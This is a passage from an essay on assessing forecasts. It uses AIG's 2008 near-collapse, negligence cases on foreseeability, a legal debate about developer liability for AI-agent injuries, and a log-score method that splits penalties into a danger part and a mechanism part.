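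### What AIG's models estimated

AIG insured a super-senior tranche only if it expected no loss, even under stress assumptions it considered conservative. It designed the contracts so that its model showed no loss with 99.85% confidence, under a scenario centred on the worst recession since the Second World War. This implies a chance of loss of about 1 in 670. An earlier version of *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) cites a memo by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers for the confidence level.

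The figure was a forecast about defaults. In the notation above, AIG had estimated the chance that L would exceed A, but the collateral it owed depended on P. AIG could not directly infer the chance that the price would fall by 15%, or that the company would have to write down its swaps, from a 99.85% chance of no default losses.

AIG Financial Products described its swaps as insensitive to normal changes in the market price of credit risk. This was reasonable for ordinary years, when very safe debt trades close to its face value and collateral calls stay small. It was little reason for confidence about a year when investors no longer trusted the ratings on mortgage debt.

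The unit also had no model of its own for valuing the tranches, which made it harder to dispute other banks' prices. Joseph Cassano, its head, said it kept a pool of easily sold securities to meet collateral calls. But AIG didn't start estimating how much cash the whole company would need under stress until the second half of 2007. Before that, Peirce reports, each part of the company had managed its own cash.

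### Public warnings about derivatives

A credit default swap is a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price or performance of something else. By 2008, people had been warning about derivatives in general for more than a decade. In 1994 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *Financial Derivatives*. The report warned that a few large dealers did most of the trading, and that the sudden failure of one could leave markets short of cash and endanger other banks. It also said that no federal regulator oversaw the derivatives units of insurance companies.

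The warning was public. In *Untangling the derivatives mess*, Loomis (1995) recounts that Senator Paul Sarbanes scolded regulators at a hearing for not taking derivatives seriously enough, and read aloud from a 1994 *Fortune* article that compared the dangers to lurking alligators. Companies and public bodies had lost billions of dollars on derivatives since the spring of 1994.

In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked for public comment on whether privately negotiated derivatives needed stricter rules. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected, and Congress temporarily blocked new rules. Born had identified the right source of danger, but her request consisted largely of questions about the market, so it is hard to treat it as a forecast of a particular event.

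Warren Buffett, the investor who then ran Berkshire Hathaway, was blunter. In early 2003 he told its shareholders that derivatives were time bombs and "financial weapons of mass destruction". In the excerpts published as *Warren Buffet on Derivatives*, he argued that credit risk had become concentrated in a few dealers who also traded heavily with one another, so trouble at one could quickly spread. He cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-failure in 1998 had led the Federal Reserve to organise a rescue.

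Other experts disagreed with Buffett. The Seattle Times' *Derivatives divide financial sages Greenspan, Buffet* (2003) contrasted his letter with the view of Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, that derivatives had made a financial crisis less likely. In *A buffetting for derivatives*, published in the trade magazine *Risk*, Rowe granted that Buffett had made some sound points but attributed his "extreme conclusions" to limited knowledge.

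Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, came closer to AIG's business in a 2005 paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* He argued that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take risks that rarely materialise but cause severe damage when they do. One of his examples was insurers that sold guarantees against default. He had identified the right kind of company and contract, but in his example the seller pays because a borrower defaults. AIG had modelled the same mechanism, although Rajan took it more seriously.

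### From the first collateral call to the rescue

In July 2007 the Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency that oversaw AIG as a whole, did a limited review of AIG Financial Products. It concluded that the risk in the swap book was too small to measure and postponed a closer look, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter *September 2008*. A week later, on 27 July, Goldman Sachs demanded $1.8 billion in collateral. Goldman cut this to $1.2 billion within days, but AIG disputed that figure too. Trading in the insured tranches had nearly stopped, so the two firms had no reliable price to settle the argument.

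Other banks also demanded collateral in the autumn of 2007. AIG reported a loss of $11.5 billion on its swaps for that year, nearly all of it in the fourth quarter. It raised $20 billion of new capital in May 2008, but the three main rating agencies still lowered its rating in May and June. By the end of July it had posted $16.5 billion in collateral. On 6 August it announced a quarterly loss of more than $5 billion.

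That month, the Office of Thrift Supervision told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it was generally comfortable with AIG's access to cash. Kevin Coffey, an analyst at the New York Fed, was not comfortable with it, and his concerns included the clauses that would trigger more collateral calls after a downgrade. At least one official had described the danger accurately about a month before it arrived, but AIG had already sold the swaps and could not easily get out of them.

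By the second week of September, AIG had about $9 billion in cash. Regulators restricted how much its insurance subsidiaries could transfer to the parent company, so the parent could not use most of the group's other liquid assets. Investors also refused to renew AIG's short-term loans. Robert Willumstad, who had become chief executive in June, looked for private investors, and on 11 September he and the financier Christopher Flowers telephoned Buffett about a possible deal. Willumstad dismissed a later proposal from Flowers as not serious, and none of the other talks succeeded.

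The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. That afternoon all three major rating agencies downgraded AIG, and the collateral calls on its multisector swaps rose by $8.6 billion.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded ($ billion) | Collateral posted ($ billion) | Shortfall ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 12 September | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
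| 15 September | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| 16 September | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

More than half of the increase on the day of the downgrade came from Société Générale. A group of banks had been discussing a private loan but withdrew after Lehman failed because they wanted to keep their cash. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion against its assets and its shares in most of its insurance subsidiaries. Further loans and investments brought the government's total commitment to $182.3 billion. AIG lost $99.3 billion that year.

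### Swaps or securities lending

Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve during the rescue, said that AIG's difficulties came mainly from the collateral calls on its swaps. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also treated the swaps as the main cause, although it described several other drains on AIG's cash. Peirce argues that AIG's securities lending was equally important and that this account leaves it out.

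In securities lending, the owner of a bond lends it to a bank or broker for a fixed period and receives cash as a deposit. The owner invests the cash and keeps part of the return. When the loan ends, the borrower returns the bond and the owner must return the cash. Owners therefore usually keep much of the cash in investments they can sell quickly.

AIG's life insurance companies lent bonds mostly for a month at a time, but by the end of 2007 AIG had put 65% of the cash they received in return into securities that depended on house prices and mortgage defaults. Other lenders in one survey held an average of 33% in comparable securities. In December 2005, when AIG Financial Products reportedly decided to stop adding to its mortgage risk, the lending programme raised its limit on mortgage-backed and similar securities from 66% to 75% of its portfolio. Staff elsewhere in the company had passed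 on their concerns, but the investment department decided to keep buying, selecting only securities with high ratings.

The programme began to run short of cash in August 2007, during the first collateral disputes. AIG lent more bonds and used the new deposits to repay borrowers who wanted their money back, so the programme grew from $70 billion in August to $94 billion in October. Borrowers knew that AIG needed them and demanded better terms. They had once deposited at least 102% of a bond's value, but by September 2008 Credit Suisse was depositing only 80% and Barclays 73%.

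Willumstad later said that securities lending had worried him more than the swaps. Collateral calls on the swaps depended on what the insured securities were worth, but a borrower of bonds could ask for its cash back because it had lost confidence in AIG or needed the money. AIG paid these borrowers $5.2 billion on 15 September. They demanded $24 billion between 12 and 30 September.

Peirce writes from the position that AIG should have been allowed to fail and that more regulation would not prevent another case like it. But McDonald and Paulson, who did not assess AIG's regulators, also found losses of similar size in the two businesses, about $21 billion from securities lending and more than $30 billion from the multisector swaps. They also calculated that eight of AIG's eleven largest American life insurers would have had negative capital at the end of 2008 without the rescue money. Eric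 Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent at the time, disputed this and told Congress that the life insurers together would have remained solvent by about $10 billion.

Either business alone could probably have exhausted AIG's cash of about $9 billion. The shortfall on the swaps reached $12.4 billion on 15 September, and securities borrowers demanded even more that month. The blame cannot be divided exactly, because losses in both businesses contributed to the downgrade that increased the collateral calls, and Dinallo testified that the disputes over swap collateral had made securities borrowers ask for their money sooner. The two businesses failed together because both were bets on American mortgages.

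The general warnings about derivatives seem incomplete, because securities lending does not require a derivative. A regulator who followed those warnings and watched only AIG's swaps would have overlooked its securities lending business, which lost about $21 billion.

### A shortage of cash or real losses

Cassano and Mark Hutchings, who ran the securities lending, both maintained that the mortgage securities would pay in full if AIG could hold on to them. On this view, AIG was a sound company that ran out of cash while prices were temporarily low. As part of the rescue, the New York Fed set up two companies, Maiden Lane II to buy the remaining mortgage securities from the lending programme and Maiden Lane III to buy the CDOs that AIG had insured. McDonald and Paulson later tested Cassano and Hutchings's claim by tracing the permanent losses of principal on each group of securities.

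| Date | Securities lending portfolio (Maiden Lane II) | Insured CDOs (Maiden Lane III) |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed's purchase, late 2008 | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| New York Fed's sale, mostly 2011–2012 | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| October 2014 | 5.1% | 12.0% |

The losses are percentages of the securities' original face value. By October 2014, 59% of the insured CDOs had lost some principal, so they would not have paid in full. About a third of the principal was outstanding, so the losses could still grow.

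A shortage of buyers also seems to have pushed prices down in 2008. The New York Fed paid $29.3 billion for the insured CDOs, or 47% of their face value. It collected $17.1 billion in interest and principal and sold the rest for $22.6 billion, a total return of about 35%. Some of this return rewarded the Fed for taking a risk when few others would, and some may reflect the government's efforts to support the economy. Even so, the prices of late 2008 implied larger losses than eventually occurred.

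AIG therefore had both a shortage of cash and real losses. These problems do not show whether the whole company was insolvent in September 2008, and McDonald and Paulson do not try to determine whether it was.

When the rescue began, AIG had already posted $22.4 billion in collateral, but the CDOs it insured had recorded no loss of principal, so a default model would still have looked correct. The losses that AIG's model was supposed to rule out came later and had reached about $9.9 billion by 2014, less than a third of the collateral that banks had demanded by 16 September 2008.

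AIG's forecast left out the collateral calls and appears to have been much too confident about defaults. The losses on many CDOs do not count as separate failures of a 99.85% forecast, because the CDOs depended on the same housing market. But when an event given a 1 in 670 chance happens, the forecaster should suspect the model before blaming bad luck.

### What Buffett had already described

Buffett also explained in his 2003 letter that many derivatives contracts require a company to provide collateral immediately if rating agencies downgrade it. The sudden demand for cash could cause a liquidity crisis, which could lead to more downgrades, and the result would be "a spiral that can lead to a corporate meltdown". He wrote this more than five years before AIG's rescue. *Derivatives are "time bombs", warns Buffett*, an article on the trade website Risk.net, repeated the whole sequence before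 the letter reached shareholders.

| Component | AIG's models | Buffett's letter | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Credit default swaps | Derivatives | Credit default swaps and securities lending |
| Kind of harm | Losses for AIG | A company's collapse, which could spread to others | AIG's near-collapse |
| Mechanism | Defaults reach the super-senior tranche | A downgrade brings collateral calls, a cash shortage and more downgrades | Falling prices and downgrades bring collateral calls, while securities borrowers demand their cash |
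| Place or victim | AIG | Blank | AIG |
| Size and timing | No loss, with 99.85% confidence | Blank | $99.3 billion loss in 2008 |

Buffett's description matches AIG closely, but it omits collateral calls triggered by a fall in the price of the insured debt, which were important at AIG. Banks had demanded $32.0 billion by the evening of 15 September, $23.4 billion of it before that day's downgrade. Earlier downgrades may have contributed to the $23.4 billion, but much of it came from the falling value of the CDOs. Buffett also imagined a company whose rating fell for reasons unrelated to its derivatives. At AIG, losses on the swaps helped cause the downgrade, which made the spiral tighter than the one he described.

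He gave no date or probability and did not name AIG or mortgages. In his letter he warned about what could happen to a type of company, and the warning would have applied equally well to several other firms. Nobody could have concluded from the letter alone that AIG was in danger.

Still, the letter makes AIG a different kind of example from the ozone hole, whose mechanism nobody could have looked up before 1985. A search of the financial press before 2007 would have turned up a good part of AIG's mechanism. Particular people missed it, mainly AIG's senior executives and officials at the Office of Thrift Supervision. John Reich, a former director of that agency, told the Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" how large AIG's swap liability was.

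Outsiders who had read Buffett's letter would have found it hard to apply his warning to AIG. The company's 2006 annual report disclosed $483.6 billion of credit default swaps but gave no details, and AIG did not publicly mention the swaps on multisector CDOs until August 2007. Its executives could have read both the letter and the contracts. They did not anticipate the collateral calls only because they had not looked at the terms.

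## Choosing how broadly to describe the forecast and the event

Depending on how broadly we describe disasters, somebody foresaw almost all of them or nobody foresaw any. For example, three accurate descriptions of the ozone hole lead to three different conclusions about how well the scientists who had warned about CFCs foresaw it.

| Level | Description of the event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in the stratosphere | Foreseen |
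| Middle | By the mid-1980s, chlorine from CFCs removes about 30% of the October ozone over Antarctica | Partly foreseen: right about the source and the harm, wrong about the size, date and place |
| Narrow | Reactions on polar clouds free the chlorine, and a cycle involving pairs of ClO molecules destroys the ozone | Not foreseen |

An assessor could describe the event even more broadly or more narrowly. With "industry will damage the atmosphere", the assessor would have to credit anyone who had complained about smoke. If the description included the exact reading over Halley in October 1983, even a chemist who had worked out the whole mechanism in 1980 would fail. All of these descriptions are true, so the facts cannot settle which one to use.

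### The Wagon Mound

Courts have faced this problem for more than a century in negligence law, which usually requires people who carelessly injure others to pay only for harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. De Villiers (2015), in *Foreseeability Decoded*, notes that the claimant therefore wants to describe the danger broadly, while the defendant wants to describe it narrowly. Courts and people assessing forecasts both have to decide whether a real event counts as the danger that was expected, although a court considers what a reasonable person should have foreseen rather than what a forecaster actually wrote.

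In the leading case, the crew of the tanker *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil at a wharf in Sydney. The oil drifted under another wharf, where men were welding. The manager there stopped the work and asked the manager of the oil company's wharf whether it was safe to go on. The oil company's manager said it was, because this oil would not normally ignite below 77 °C and could not get that hot while floating on water. The men went back to welding. Sparks landed on a piece of cotton floating with some debris, and the cotton smouldered until it was hot enough to light the oil. The fire badly damaged the wharf and two ships.

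The Australian court found that the tanker's charterers could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. But it had to follow a 1921 English decision, which made people liable for all the direct results of their carelessness. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which heard the final appeal, rejected that decision. Its new test was whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". A reasonable person would have expected the oil to pollute the wharf but not to burn it, so the charterers did not have to pay for the fire.

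The outcome now depended on how broadly the Privy Council defined the "kind" of harm. If the kind was damage to a wharf from spilled oil, the charterers should have foreseen it. They won because the Privy Council treated pollution and fire as different kinds.

### Burns from a lamp and burns from a lid

Two years later, British judges had to apply the new test to two accidents in which an unexpected explosion burned somebody. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a House of Lords case, Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps to warn traffic. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went into the tent to explore. The younger, Hughes, knocked a lamp into the hole, where some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded. He fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because experts agreed that nobody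 would have expected an explosion.

The House of Lords allowed his appeal. Lord Reid reasoned that the lamp was a known source of danger, even though it "behaved in an unpredictable way". Anyone could have foreseen that a child playing with it might get burned. The workers' employer could escape liability only if the damage was different in kind from what was foreseeable, and burns that were worse than expected did not meet that test. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and exploding was too fine. It would allow a boy to claim if he set his clothes alight with the lamp, but not if the lamp exploded in his face.

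Lord Reid also set a limit, using an earlier case in which a man had dropped an urn of hot tea and scalded some children. If the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, Lord Reid said, the owner of the building would not have been liable merely for failing to move the children out of the way, because the falling ceiling would have been a new and unexpected cause.

The Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) nine months later. The Turner factory hardened metal parts in baths of molten sodium cyanide at 800 °C. Loose asbestos and cement covers kept the heat in, and factories had used such covers for more than twenty years. A worker accidentally knocked a cover into a bath. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who had come to give the foreman a message. Experiments after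 the accident showed that above 500 °C the cover material releases water, which turns to steam and throws the liquid out.

Doughty's lawyer relied on the decision about the lamp. Everyone at the factory knew that an object falling into the bath could splash people and burn them, so he argued that the eruption was just a bigger splash. Lord Pearce thought this "quite unrealistic", because a chemical change beneath the surface had thrown the liquid out. Lord Justice Diplock distinguished the known risk that a falling cover would splash people within about a foot of the bath from the unknown risk that a submerged cover would explode and throw liquid over a wide area. Only the explosion happened, so Doughty lost the £150 that the trial judge had awarded him.

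### Whether the two decisions fit together

Neither the judges' references to kinds of damage nor Lord Reid's phrase "a known source of danger" explains the different results. If burns from a lamp fire and a lamp explosion are the same kind of harm, burns from a splash and an eruption seem to be too. The molten liquid was at least as obvious a danger as the lamp, and the Court of Appeal's point that nobody had suspected the cover applies equally to the paraffin vapour.

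The precautions explain the difference better. A worker who stayed behind to keep children away from the lamps would have prevented both the explosion and any ordinary burn, and the Post Office should have left somebody there anyway. Workers had to lower things gently into the bath and stand a little way back to avoid splashes. Neither precaution would have helped Doughty. The cover slid in without a splash, and Lord Pearce concluded that Doughty had come within splashing distance only later, if at all.

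Fastening the cover in place would have prevented both the splash and the eruption. If a careful employer would have fastened it to avoid splashes, Doughty's case looks much like Hughes's. The judges did not think the factory owed him that precaution against an eruption. They said that, given what people knew at the time, the factory could have deliberately dipped the cover into the bath without being negligent. So the two decisions can be reconciled, but only by also judging which precautions a reasonable employer would have taken.

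### Frostbite, rats and infected blood

Later judges also struggled to decide what counts as the same "kind" of harm. In 1967 an English court considered a van driver who got frostbite after his employer sent him on a winter journey with at least twenty hours of driving. Frostbite was very rare in England, but the court held that it was the same kind of injury as chilblains, the painful swellings that cold weather often causes. Two years later another judge considered a farm worker who had caught Weil's disease, a rare infection, from rats' urine. The judge accepted that a farmer could foresee rat bites and contaminated food, but refused to treat every illness from rats as one kind of harm. His decision did not depend on this point, because he had already found that the farmers were not careless. Decades later, a building worker who caught the same disease won his case because by then the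 danger was well known in that kind of workplace.

Early cases of HIV from blood transfusions raised the same question. Doctors had recognised since 1966 that transfusions might spread cytomegalovirus, and they knew that blood could carry several of the infections that later became signs of AIDS. Yet early in the epidemic, defendants who had carelessly ordered or given transfusions escaped liability. De Villiers defends these results because scientists could not have predicted how a transfusion would lead to AIDS before researchers isolated HIV in 1983 and confirmed its link to the disease in 1984. He also argues that HIV was not a "mere variant" of known viruses, because it mutates unusually fast, can infect cells that are not dividing, and has genes that similar viruses lack.

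The late discovery of HIV is a good reason not to blame a blood bank for failing to test for it, since the bank needed to know the particular virus to choose a laboratory test. The virus's biology is a weaker excuse. Its mutation rate matters to someone developing a vaccine, but a doctor deciding whether a patient needs a transfusion has much the same choice whichever virus the blood might carry. The doctor could have prevented an infection by cancelling an unnecessary transfusion, and the general warning that blood carries disease was enough reason to do so, unless the known infections were too rare or mild to affect the decision.

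### Morris's objection

Clarence Morris, an American law professor, thought that some accidents were so typical that any jury would call them foreseeable, and others so freakish that no jury would. For the great majority in between, he argued, the verdict depended on how the court described the facts. Courts called an accident unforeseeable if they described its facts in detail, and foreseeable if they described them generally. Witt and Savige (2023), in *Foreseeability Conventions*, quote his complaint that there was "no authoritative guide to the proper way to describe facts".

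The cases above fit his claim.

| Accident | Broad description | Narrow description | Level used | Result for the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spill in Sydney | Spilled oil damages a wharf | Oil catches fire on water | Narrow | Lost |
| Lamp in a manhole | A lamp burns a child | Paraffin vapour explodes | Broad | Won |
| Cover in a hot bath | Hot liquid burns a visitor | A cover reacts and makes the liquid erupt | Narrow | Lost |
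| Winter van journey | Cold injures a driver | A driver gets frostbite in England | Broad | Won |
| Rats on a farm | Rats make a worker ill | Rats' urine gives a worker Weil's disease | Narrow | Lost |
| Early HIV transfusions | Blood infects a patient | Blood infects a patient with HIV | Narrow | Lost |

The pattern shows that anyone who knew which description the judges had picked could have guessed the result, but it does not prove that the judges picked it to get the result they wanted.

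The legal philosopher Michael Moore calls this the multiple description problem. He argues that the difficulty comes from the many true descriptions of any event, so even a perfectly clear definition of "foreseeable" would not remove it. For example, the same fire can be truly described as a fire, a hot fire, a yellow fire or a hot yellow fire.

Witt and Savige agree that foreseeability has no fixed meaning in the abstract, but they argue that lawyers have settled on shared conventions for common types of case. Some conventions determine whether an event counts as foreseeable. For example, American courts generally treat an attempt to rescue a person in danger as foreseeable, however unlikely it was. Other conventions set how much detail to use in describing the event, and these differ between areas of law.

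Contract law uses a narrow description. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case, a carrier failed to deliver a mill's crankshaft as agreed, and the mill lost profits. The court held that the carrier had to pay for losses arising from special circumstances only if the mill's owners had told the carrier about those circumstances. Criminal law also tends to use a narrow description, to avoid unduly harsh punishment. After an explosion of accumulated dust killed six workers at a chewing-gum factory, a New York court held that the particular explosion was not foreseeable enough for a criminal conviction, although the company had known an explosion was possible. Witt and Savige think the company would have been liable in a civil case.

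Moore doubts that conventions can solve the problem, because they conflict. When a ship breaks loose and blocks a river, the resulting flood is the expected kind of harm under the convention "property damage" but not under "collision damage". Witt and Savige answer that each side proposes a description, so a judge usually chooses between two rather than from an endless list, and can ask which better serves the aims of that area of law. The choice then guides later cases.

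This explains well how courts cope, but it helps less with disasters. Witt and Savige concede that conventions are of little use for events that take no regular form, and the discovery of the ozone hole happened only once. Legal conventions also serve purposes such as compensating victims and discouraging carelessness, so a court may call every rescuer foreseeable even when nobody foresaw the rescue. Morris's objection therefore still applies to most attempts to judge a forecaster. An assessor has to choose how broadly to describe the forecast and the event, and give a reason for that choice.

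### Injuries caused by AI agents

Lawyers are now having the same argument about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital where an agent that schedules operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list. The patient dies, and the family sues the developer. The developer replies that nobody could have predicted this particular interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data.

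Foreseeability can come up at three stages of an American negligence case. The judge decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. The jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless and whether the carelessness was connected closely enough to the injury (proximate cause). Courts in some states, such as New York, look closely at the facts of the case when deciding whether a duty existed, so the developer might win before a jury hears the case.

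Abungu wants judges in those states to define foreseeable harm more broadly at the duty stage, so that it includes any personal injury resulting from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intend). His main reason is that developers chose to build powerful systems that are hard to understand and predict, so they should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence. He reports that two other legal scholars take similar positions. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch argues that liability is possible as long as the category of harm was foreseeable.

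One objection is that developers would become liable for almost anything, since misuse, malfunction and misalignment together cover nearly every way an agent could hurt somebody. Fear of lawsuits might then keep useful products off the market. Abungu replies that a duty of care does not by itself make anyone liable. The family would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the death was not too remote a result. He also excludes purely financial losses.

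That reply mostly works for his own proposal, but it postpones the choice of how broad a description to use. At the proximate-cause stage, the developer can argue again that the chain of events was unexpected, and the jury then has to decide how much detail matters. Weil's proposal is more vulnerable to the objection because he would use the broad description at that stage. Even then, a developer who had taken reasonable care would not be negligent.

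Another objection, from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, is that liability for unforeseeable harm does not make people more careful, since nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that this liability may still encourage general precautions, such as using systems that are easier to understand. This is plausible where general precautions exist. For example, the Post Office could have protected Hughes without knowing anything about paraffin vapour.

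A category that suits a court can still be too broad for a forecast. For example, a prediction that an AI agent will one day injure someone through misuse, malfunction or misalignment could hardly turn out to be wrong.

### Rules for choosing a level

An assessor can start with the forecaster's own words, much as the court in *Hadley* looked at what the mill's owners had told the carrier. The National Academy of Sciences gave percentages for global ozone, so an assessor should judge its panels by those figures and count the ozone hole against them. Molina and Rowland's basic claim about CFCs was broader and turned out to be right. Using the original wording stops an assessor from quietly rewriting a forecast, but it favours vague forecasters. Warren Buffett's warning about derivatives, for example, was so general that hardly anything could have contradicted it. The assessor should therefore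 also record how many outcomes the forecast ruled out.

It is also best to fix the level before looking at the outcome. For a forecast that is still open, this means writing down now which events would count as a success. It is too late to do this for the ozone hole, but the assessor could give the Academy's 1984 report to a colleague who had never heard of the hole and ask what would confirm its forecast. The colleague would probably write "global ozone falls by 2–4%" and have no reason to mention the season. The rule's weakness is that a list made in advance leaves out whatever nobody had thought of, but the assessor can add the season later and mark it "blank".

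If the purpose is prevention, the most useful description distinguishes between mechanisms only when they call for different precautions. It did not matter whether the lamp in Edinburgh would burn or explode, because the precaution was the same. The mechanism did matter at AIG, because a company worried about defaults looks for safer debt to insure, while one worried about collateral calls keeps more cash. For the ozone hole, it depended on who was using the forecast. A government deciding whether to restrict CFCs had the same choice under either mechanism, but the mechanism affected where and when a scientist would choose to measure ozone.

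On its own, this rule is too generous. *Negligence in the Air* (Hurd and Moore, 2002) discusses an English case of 1874 in which a shipowner carried sheep without the pens required by a law on contagious animal diseases. A storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens might well have saved them, but the court refused to make the shipowner pay because the law was meant to prevent disease. Similarly, someone who recommended pens to stop an infection would not have foreseen a storm. An assessor should use the precaution test only to compare descriptions that share a source and a kind of harm, so that a forecaster doesn't get credit for a precaution that happens to help against a different danger.

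The cost of the precaution matters too. In a second case about the fire in Sydney, according to Hurd and Moore, the Privy Council asked whether the fire was foreseeable enough given how serious it would be and how easily the crew could have removed the risk. A broad warning may justify no longer spilling oil into a harbour, which costs little, but may not justify closing the harbour.

The assessor can also report the verdict at more than one level of detail. For ozone, the assessor would give all three verdicts, from "foreseen" to "not foreseen", with the description that leads to each, so that readers can see where the verdict changes. The drawback is that the forecasters' admirers will quote only the first verdict and their critics only the last. Two or three levels are usually enough, and the assessor should say in advance which one will count most. A defender and a doubter of the forecast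 could also each propose a description. If both descriptions lead to the same verdict, there is no need to argue about the level.

The rules can still lead to different verdicts. The Academy's panels were wrong about ozone when judged by their own figures, but their warning was good enough for a government deciding whether to restrict CFCs. The precaution test is better for deciding whether the warning was worth acting on, and the forecaster's own words are more useful for judging how far to trust their next forecast.

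## Scoring forecasts that got the danger right and the mechanism wrong

An assessor first decides how broadly to describe the forecast and the event. The scoring method then depends on whether the forecaster gave probabilities. The people who warned about CFCs and derivatives gave none, so an assessor can only grade each component of their warnings. If forecasters do give probabilities, the assessor can calculate separate penalties for misjudging the danger and misjudging the mechanism.

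### Grading warnings that have no probabilities

The table compares the ozone forecast with the ozone hole, and three warnings about derivatives with the near-collapse of AIG.

| Component | Ozone forecast | General Accounting Office, 1994 | Buffett, 2003 | Rajan, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Right | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right |
| Kind of harm | Right | Right | Right | Right |
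| Mechanism | Wrong | Blank | Partly right | Wrong |
| Place or victim | Wrong | Partly right | Blank | Partly right |
| Size and timing | Wrong | Blank | Blank | Blank |

Securities lending does not require a derivative, so the three warnings about derivatives covered only part of the source. About a fifth of the ozone loss involved bromine, but the bromine cycle also requires chlorine, so the ozone forecast gets full credit for the source.

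The General Accounting Office described what might follow the failure of a large dealer but not what would make one fail. It gets some credit for identifying the victim because it mentioned the derivatives units of insurance companies. Rajan gets the same credit for writing about insurers that sold guarantees against default, though he expected them to lose money through defaults. Buffett described collateral calls after a downgrade but not after a fall in the price of the insured debt.

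These grades can be turned into points, but the ranking then depends on how many points the assessor assigns to each grade. With one point for "right", half a point for "partly right" and nothing for "blank" or "wrong", all four forecasts score 2. If the assessor also deducts a point for each "wrong", the ozone forecast falls to −1 and Rajan's warning to 1, while the other two stay at 2.

Deducting points also favours vague forecasters such as Buffett. But without deductions, a forecaster could guess in every row without risking any points. A fair penalty would depend on how confident the forecaster was, which the table doesn't record. A chemist who thought the greatest loss would probably be near 40 km and a chemist who was certain of it would both be marked "wrong".

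The table also doesn't show how hard each answer was. Buffett could point to a hedge fund that had nearly failed five years earlier, whereas nobody had seen a hole in the ozone layer. The three wrong answers in the ozone column are also partly one mistake, since they all follow from the missed chemistry. An assessor should therefore not add up the grades, but can use them to find where a forecaster's knowledge ended.

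### Splitting the log score into danger and mechanism

Under the log score, a forecaster's penalty is −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happened. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and one more bit for each further halving. This is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probabilities they believe.

The chance that an event happens through a particular mechanism is the chance of the event multiplied by the chance of that mechanism if the event happens:

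P(event and mechanism) = P(event) × P(mechanism given event)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the penalty splits into two parts:

−log P(event and mechanism) = −log P(event) − log P(mechanism given event)

The danger part, −log P(event), penalizes the forecaster for doubting that the event would happen. The mechanism part, −log P(mechanism given event), penalizes them for expecting it to happen in some other way. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is −log(1 − P(event)) and there is no mechanism part.

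In an invented example, a town asks three people how likely its tap water is to become unsafe to drink in the next ten years, and how they would divide that probability between broken pipes, floods, pump failures and "something else". A planner gives a probability of 0.6 and assigns 20% of it to something else. A pipe specialist also gives 0.6 but assigns only 1% of it to something else. A sceptic gives 0.05 and assigns 20% of it to something else. Eight years later, a supplier delivers a contaminated batch of treatment chemicals, a mechanism not on the list, and the water becomes unsafe.

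| Forecaster | Probability of the danger | Share for unlisted mechanisms | Danger part (bits) | Mechanism part (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 3.06 |
| Specialist | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 6.64 | 7.38 |
| Sceptic | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.32 | 2.32 | 6.64 |

The specialist scored far better than the sceptic on the danger but worse in total. The specialist gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.6%, while the sceptic gave it 1%. The sceptic thought the danger very unlikely but gave more weight to a mechanism that nobody had described. The planner gave the outcome 12%, which is 20 times the specialist's figure, a difference of 4.32 bits.

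If the water had stayed safe, the sceptic's penalty would have been only 0.07 bits, and the planner and the specialist would each have had a penalty of 1.32 bits. One event is therefore weak evidence about who forecasts well, and comparing forecasters reliably requires many warnings.

The mechanisms on the list must not overlap, because each event has to belong to exactly one. Both the swaps and the securities lending drained cash at AIG, so a list for that case would need an entry for the two together.

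AIG's model put the probability that a tranche would suffer no loss at 99.85%. For a tranche that later lost principal, the penalty would be −log₂ 0.0015, or about 9.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecaster who had given a loss a 50% chance. But this probability can't be used to score the model on the collateral calls, because the model covered only defaults.

An assessor should not fill this kind of gap by inventing a probability, because the score would then mostly measure the assessor's guess. A chemist in 1984 who gave one chance in 100 to a large ozone loss through some unknown reaction would receive a penalty of 6.6 bits, and one who gave it one chance in 10,000 would receive 13.3 bits, but nobody wrote down either figure.

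### How much the mechanism should count

Many people would feel that the specialist deserves a better result than the sceptic, having warned the town of a real danger. An assessor who agrees can multiply the mechanism part by a weight, λ:

Penalty = −log P(event) − λ log P(mechanism given event)

When λ is 0, the assessor ignores the mechanism. When λ is 0.5, each bit of the mechanism part adds half a bit to the penalty, and when λ is 1, the penalty is the ordinary log score.

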